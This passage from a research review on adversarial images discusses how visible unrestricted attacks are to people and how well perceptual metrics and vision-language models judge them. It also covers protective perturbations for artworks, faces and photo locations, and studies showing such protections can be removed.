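A correlation of 1 would mean that the more successful of any two attacks was always the more visible one. Six points can be put in 720 orders, and 42 of them give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, so a result like this would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation also depends on how visibility is measured and which attacks are included. If visibility means the gap from real photographs instead of the raw rating, ACA and SemanticAdv swap places, the correlation drops to 0.71, and the probability of a result this strong by chance rises to 14%. Including GA-DMI-FSA, which has both the lowest fooling rate and the smallest gap, raises the correlation to 0.89 for the raw rating and 0.82 for the gap.

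The more successful attacks in this set probably do tend to be more visible, but the strength of that tendency is quite uncertain. Because each attack ran at one setting, the results are little guide to what happens when someone strengthens a single attack. The tendency may also come partly from selection, since viewers rated only the images that fooled the network. An attack that succeeds on 8% of pictures probably does so on those nearest to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough, while NCF's images include the difficult pictures as well.

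In a separate analysis, Fazlija and colleagues compared each image's rating with the number of other networks it fooled, from none to four. Within each attack, they found almost no relationship, with correlations from −0.16 to 0.08. The alterations in images that transfer widely are thus about as visible as those in other images from the same attack, though visibility could still differ greatly between attacks.

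### Metrics that rank the attacks backwards

The Fréchet distance in SCOOTER compares whole collections of images with the same formula as FID, but takes its lists of numbers from a newer network, DINOv2. NCF had the best score, 147, and AdvPP the worst, 1,865. The six attacks rank in exactly the reverse order of the viewers' ranking by average rating. NCF also came first on a combined score from eight metrics, while AdvPP and ACA took the last two places.

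A likely cause is the number of images in each collection. NCF fooled the network on about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs, so its collection shows nearly the same range of subjects as the originals. AdvPP's collection has only 241 images, which can cover at most a quarter of the roughly 1,000 classes. A collection that small would differ from the full set even if its images were unaltered. The Fréchet distance may therefore reflect the success rate more than the image quality. Scoring 241 randomly chosen originals against the full set would show how much of AdvPP's poor score comes from the small size of its collection.

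Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 full-reference metrics on single images. The table gives the best metric for each attack and its rank correlation with the viewers' ratings. The number of ratings per image follows from the number of participants.

| Attack | Images rated | Ratings per image | Best metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
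| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

TOPIQ, a neural network that compares the two images' content and fine detail, was the most consistent of the 15, but its result exceeded 0.3 only for SemanticAdv and was slightly negative for cAdv.

### Why agreement is so much worse than for added noise

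For added noise, Fezza and colleagues found rank correlations of up to 0.97. These differ from the SCOOTER correlations partly because the amount of damage varied widely in their test. The SCOOTER correlations are for images from one attack at a time, and most NCF images were near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict.

The averages for single images are also unreliable when they come from one or two people. Suppose that real differences between images account for a share s of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest is disagreement between viewers. With k ratings per image, the highest correlation that even a perfect metric could reach is

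$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{k\,s}{1+(k-1)\,s}}$$

If s is 20%, the limit is about 0.55 for NCF, which has 1.7 ratings per image, and 0.85 for AdvPP, which has 10.4. Too few ratings could therefore explain some of the weak result for NCF, but they can't explain AdvPP's 0.10.

The remaining explanation is that the metrics did not measure what the viewers were judging. SCOOTER's viewers judged each picture by itself, whereas Fezza and colleagues' viewers compared it with the original, as a full-reference metric does. To SCOOTER's viewers, a white wall recoloured blue looks fine, but a small patch of purple on a lawn looks wrong immediately. With added noise, a picture that differs more from its original nearly always looks less natural, but this is not reliably true of recolouring.

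In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) separated the size of an edit from its plausibility. Deng used a diffusion model to replace objects in 60 photographs with plausible or implausible alternatives. In one picture, a dog became either a cat or a toaster within the same outline. Deng tracked the eyes of 59 people through their webcams while they judged whether each picture had been altered.

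Large edits held people's gaze for about 60% of the viewing time and small ones for 16%, and plausibility had no detectable effect on gaze time. But an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, while edit size had a weaker effect that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A metric based on pixel differences would therefore predict where people look better than what they conclude, because it can measure the size of an edit but not whether an object, such as a toaster on a bed, is plausible.

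The diffusion attacks redraw the picture, so edges and textures may move slightly, and metrics such as SSIM penalise even these small shifts heavily.

### Vision-language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same instructions as the participants and had it rate every image separately on the same scale. This costs at most about $5 per attack, while a study with people costs about £215. The last column shows how often the model gave real images a positive rating and adversarial images a negative one.

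| Images | Mean rating, people | Mean rating, GPT-4o | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's on the obvious attacks, but on average it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified. It can serve as a cheap first screen if researchers rely only on low average ratings, which are good evidence of visible changes because the model rarely gave real photographs low ratings. A high average is little evidence that images look unmodified, since people noticed changes that the model missed.

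Several studies have tested newer models on related tasks, but none described here used images from unrestricted attacks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on real and AI-generated faces. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated faces but also misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

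Other models were far more biased. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, and Llama 4 Maverick identified only 9.1% of the faces made by ChatGPT as fake. If they were used to judge attacks, Claude would fail almost any attack and Llama would pass almost any. The judgements were also unstable. Each model was given four labelled examples before the test, and on average about a quarter of its answers changed at least once over six runs with different examples. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to random variation between runs. A researcher who uses such a model to judge an attack should therefore include untouched pictures to measure its false-alarm rate, as a study with human viewers must.

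Results on wholly generated images vary with the generator and the model. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right about 78.8% of faces on average, but the six models tested detected only 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models a wider range of questions about generated images, including their quality and authenticity. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best of five human experts by about eight percentage points overall, while most models scored around 60%.

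Edited photographs are closer to what unrestricted attacks produce, and models do much worse on them. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photographs that Google's Nano-Banana editor had changed to follow a written instruction, such as to remove a sign. They report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random edited picture as more suspicious than a random authentic one, so guessing gives 50%. The best of five open vision-language models reached 55.6%, and no existing detector passed 58%. The five models were small or medium-sized, so the leading commercial models may do better.

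Models can also miss edits to familiar pictures. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models on edited versions of famous photographs. When an edit had removed a public figure, models still named that person in up to 72.7% of their answers. Some models could tell a replacement face from the original when shown only the faces, but still judged the full edited photograph authentic.

Training a model for the task helps a great deal on the kinds of pictures it was trained on. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, rewarded a small model for correct verdicts and for marking the edited area accurately. It had the highest detection accuracy of the methods they compared on all four test collections, though its training data included pictures from the same collections. Nguyen and colleagues used their own training to raise a small model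 to 93.1% and three specialised forensic detectors to between 98.7% and 100%.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked what the trained detectors had learned. Nano-Banana regenerates the whole photograph even when it changes one object, so it may leave faint traces everywhere. In one set of pictures, they put the original content back into the edited area, so the edit was gone but the rest of the picture still came from Nano-Banana. In another, they pasted only the edited area into the untouched photograph. TruFor, one of the forensic detectors, scored 82.4% on the pictures with no edit left in them and 71.9% on those that contained the whole edit. On edits by another program, Qwen-Image-Edit, the three forensic detectors' scores fell to between 41% and 70%. A detector trained on images from DiffAttack or ACA could make the same mistake and learn to recognise the diffusion model behind the attack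 instead of the changes that people notice.

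## Perturbations that people add to protect their own pictures

An artist who posts a painting online may first add adversarial noise, so that an image generator trained on the file can't copy the artist's style. Other people perturb a portrait so that a program can't put their face on someone else's body, or a holiday photograph so that a model can't work out where they took it. The calculations resemble those in an attack, but the priorities differ. An attacker doesn't mind if a picture looks slightly worse, as long as nobody becomes suspicious. Owners don't need to hide the change and may even announce it, but they are left with the worse picture, so it must still look good enough for them to post.

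### How much visible change artists accept

Glaze is a free program that Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, developed with professional artists. It is meant to stop people from training an existing image generator further on one artist's works, which can take as few as 20 pictures. For an artwork x, Glaze first makes a copy, Ω(x, T), with the same subject in a different style T, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting. It then looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

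$$\lVert\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here Φ is the generator's image encoder. The first term pulls the artwork's encoding towards the copy's, and since the two pictures share a subject, this mostly changes the style. The second term is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds p, and α sets how steeply it rises after that. So p limits LPIPS distance rather than brightness steps. For rough comparison, the attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues at 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067.

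Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and perturbed artworks and asked whether they would post the perturbed version on their own website instead of the original. Artists also compared generated imitations with real works and rated how well the protection had worked.

| LPIPS limit p | Willing to post | Rated the protection successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | not applicable | 4.6% |
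| 0.03 | 94.3% | not reported |
| 0.05 | more than 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.2 | 32.8% | 96.1% |

Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 adds less than three points of protection and puts off about 60% of artists. Protection levels off while quality keeps falling, much as they did when VCPro ran for more iterations. Shan and colleagues chose 0.05 for their experiments.

A third of the artists would accept a clearly visible change, which surprised the researchers. The artists explained that losing their style would be devastating, and many already add watermarks or post at low resolution, so the pictures they would otherwise post were often flawed anyway. But they were only answering a survey question, without having to post the picture. They also came through professional networks and most were worried about imitation, so artists who worry less about AI would probably accept less visible change.

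### Whether the protection lasts

Shan and colleagues warned that future countermeasures might defeat Glaze and expose works that artists had already posted. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that this was already possible. They tested Glaze and two similar tools on works by ten artists. Using widely available image-processing tools, they made imitations from the protected works, and viewers, on average, liked these about as much as imitations from unprotected ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more recent protections. Part of the weakness may come from the perturbations themselves, since *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes recurring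 patterns in Glaze's perturbations that make them easier to remove.

The original Glaze study reported success rates above 85% even against countermeasures. Artists in that study judged whether the protection had succeeded, while online workers in the study by Hönig and colleagues chose between two imitations. The later study also used stronger countermeasures, which probably matters more than the wording of the question.

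Artists cannot rely on stronger noise, because Hönig and colleagues had already set every tool to its maximum protection. The artist also has to act first, and always gives up some quality for protection that may be temporary. A copier can keep the file and wait for a better method, and an updated version of Glaze does not protect pictures that people have already downloaded.

### Protecting a face

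A face-swapping program takes the identity from one person's portrait and puts it on another person's picture. The method in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* adds noise to the portrait and changes its lighting, so that the program extracts the wrong identity. The protection counts as successful if a separate face-recognition network, choosing among 1,000 people, no longer picks the person in the portrait as the best match for the swapped face. The paper's noise budgets are 0.02 and 0.05, or about 5/255 and 13/255.

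| Face-swapping program | Unprotected | Noise only, 0.02 | Noise only, 0.05 | Noise at 0.02 and relighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 44.4% | 62.8% | 79.6% |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 69.9% |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 36.6% | 58.8% | 81.1% |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 88.7% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Diffface | 0.9% | 46.2% | 30.9% | 90.2% |

More noise protects better against four of the five programs. The drop for Diffface may be a misprint, because the paper's other measures of identity show stronger protection against it at 0.05. Relighting helps more than the extra noise against every program, but the noise budget doesn't include it, so only viewers can judge how much it harms the picture's appearance.

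The 72 viewers saw each picture for two seconds and rated its artefacts from 1 (certain that there are none) to 5 (strong artefacts everywhere). A 4 meant strong artefacts on the face that harmed the picture's quality. The study included two older protections, CMUA and Disrupt Attack.

| Pictures | Noise budget | Success over the five programs | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | none | 1–45% | 7.4% |
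| Noise and relighting | 0.02 | 70–97% | 34.5% |
| CMUA | 0.05 | 5–69% | 61.1% |
| Disrupt Attack | 0.05 | 10–79% | 74.1% |

The new method protects pictures better than CMUA and Disrupt Attack, and its pictures look better. The paper overstates the result when it calls the effect on quality minimal, because raters reported strong artefacts a third of the time. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as flagging a picture, d′ is about 1.0 for the new method, 1.7 for CMUA and 2.1 for Disrupt Attack. CMUA and Disrupt Attack had two and a half times the noise budget, so the ratings can't show whether relighting looks better than noise that protects equally well.

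Owners can adjust how far the lighting may depart from normal. Making the penalty on unusual lighting ten times heavier lowers the protection's success rate from 79.6% to 66.5% on MegaGAN, and from 69.9% to 42.6% on SimSwap. Whether that loss is acceptable may depend on whether the owner cares more about how their face is lit or about preventing blackmail.

### Hiding where someone took a photograph

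Models that answer questions about pictures can often use plants, buildings or road markings to infer where a picture was taken. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tailors its noise to such clues. The program cuts a photograph into at most 64 blocks and lists the clues in each, such as a red double-decker bus. For each block, it searches a large collection of encoded pictures for the one least like those clues, and a trained network turns that encoding into noise for that block.

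They tested 500 photographs on seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured the protection rate, which is the percentage fall in the number of correct locations. At 16/255, the average rate was 33.8% for the neighbourhood and 33.5% for the street block, so about two thirds of the correct answers remained. The best older method averaged 19.4% and 16.8%. Protection generally fell at 8/255, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the older methods gave almost none.

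One model, InternVL, showed the reverse pattern: the smaller budget gave more protection at both levels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks on reasoning may work differently from attacks on perception, but chance is a simpler explanation. The model's street-block percentages are consistent with a total of only 12 correctly located photographs, so one photograph would change the rate by about eight percentage points. Its answers are also unstable. Adding a line break to the question changed its answer for one photograph from San Francisco to Oakland.

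The comparison of budgets shows how much an owner gains from more noise, but not how much the noise degrades the picture. Zhang and colleagues judged visual quality by inspecting examples themselves and report no viewer test. They call the noise largely imperceptible at both strengths, which is doubtful at 16/255 because viewers often flagged M-Attack-V2's images at that budget.

Their method failed against all seven models on only two photographs, both of which contained readable text naming the place. An owner could cover such text. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) extends this idea to other clues. A vision-language model lists the details that reveal the location, the user accepts or rejects each proposed edit, and an image generator repaints the accepted areas. The model then checks whether the edited image still reveals the location.

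Jin and colleagues compared this with other protections. The quality scores below come from 100 street photographs. The last column gives the share of 500 photographs that Gemini 3.1 Pro located to within 500 metres. Without any protection, it located 40.2% of them.

| Protection | SSIM | LPIPS | PSNR | Pixels changed | Still located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred text | 0.997 | 0.006 | 47.7 dB | 0.5% | 37.6% |
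| MM-PGD (noise, 8/255) | 0.989 | 0.035 | 45.5 dB | 61.3% | 30.4% |
| Random speckle | 0.957 | 0.143 | 36.3 dB | 9.8% | 28.0% |
| GeoShield (noise, 8/255) | 0.852 | 0.273 | 34.2 dB | 99.3% | 25.2% |
| Redrawn by GPT-Image-2 | 0.861 | 0.140 | 27.4 dB | 99.8% | 17.4% |
| VeilLens | 0.920 | 0.109 | 28.7 dB | 19.7% | 14.6% |

MM-PGD and GeoShield have the same perturbation budget, but GeoShield's LPIPS is almost eight times as high. MM-PGD confines its noise to regions that matter to two scene classifiers, while GeoShield covers nearly the whole photograph.

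VeilLens's ranking also depends on the metric. It beats GeoShield on SSIM and LPIPS but is more than 5 dB worse on PSNR, because repainting changes some pixels by large amounts. On MUSIQ, which rates a picture without comparing it to the original, GPT-Image-2's versions even score higher (47.0) than the untouched photographs (37.9). A redrawn street may look cleaner, but it doesn't help an owner who wants a record of what was there.

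Jin and colleagues also asked 25 people which version of a photo they would share in six situations, and the participants chose the protected version in 106 of 150 answers. They had seen what a model could infer from each photo, so they were weighing privacy against quality, as an owner would. The result doesn't show that they found the protected versions equally good to look at.

### Choosing a strength for one picture

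Suppose protection is worth V to the owner, works with probability P(s) at strength s, and costs C(s) in lost quality. Raising the strength from s₁ to s₂ then pays only if

$$V\,[P(s_2)-P(s_1)]>C(s_2)-C(s_1)$$

If the artists' ratings of Glaze stand in for P, raising the perturbation strength from 0.05 to 0.2 increases P by 0.028. To justify the stronger setting, the protection must be worth at least 36 times the extra loss of quality. That may be true for an illustrator whose income depends on one recognisable style, but probably not for someone who paints as a hobby. If copiers can remove the noise at any strength, P barely rises, so the weakest setting, or no perturbation, is best.

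The kind of quality loss matters as well as the amount. In a portfolio, noise can spoil the brushwork and colour that clients judge, although an artist can keep a clean file for buyers. Some grain may be acceptable in a family snapshot if everyone remains recognisable, but the family may object to a relit face or a missing background. A photograph that shows customers how to find a shop needs its street signs, so protection that hides the location would defeat its purpose. VeilLens lets users choose how precise a location to hide, which is easier to match to a picture's purpose than a number of brightness steps.

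The same budget also distorts some pictures more visibly than others. *IPV-Bench* (2026), which tests protections against programs that turn pictures into video, found an average LPIPS of 0.17 on artworks and 0.27 on natural scenes at a fixed budget. The dense detail of artworks masks more of the noise. No category of picture was systematically easier to protect.

Averages for whole categories can hide large differences between individual pictures. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six protections on 300 artworks at strengths from 2/255 to 18/255. At the same strength, some artworks were well protected and others hardly at all, and these differences were larger than those between repeated training runs of the generator. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

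Their program, PATINA, uses this regularity. It runs one short trial protection on an artwork, predicts how well each combination of method and strength would work, and picks the weakest one that gives the protection the artist wants. Kang and colleagues compared it with using a single combination for every artwork, with average LPIPS limited to 0.15. An artwork fell short if its protection was below the level at which their raters judged that about half of the imitations had failed. By one measure of style, 17.8% of artworks fell short with the single combination and 3.8% with PATINA. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, the shares were 48.4% and 3.0%.

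These comparisons measure visible quality with LPIPS rather than artists' own judgments, so the gain in visible quality is less certain than the gain in protection. PATINA also can't protect most artworks, at any strength, from an imitator who thoroughly cleans the files first. But artists can set their own limit on visible change, and the program warns them before they post if it expects no combination within that limit to work.
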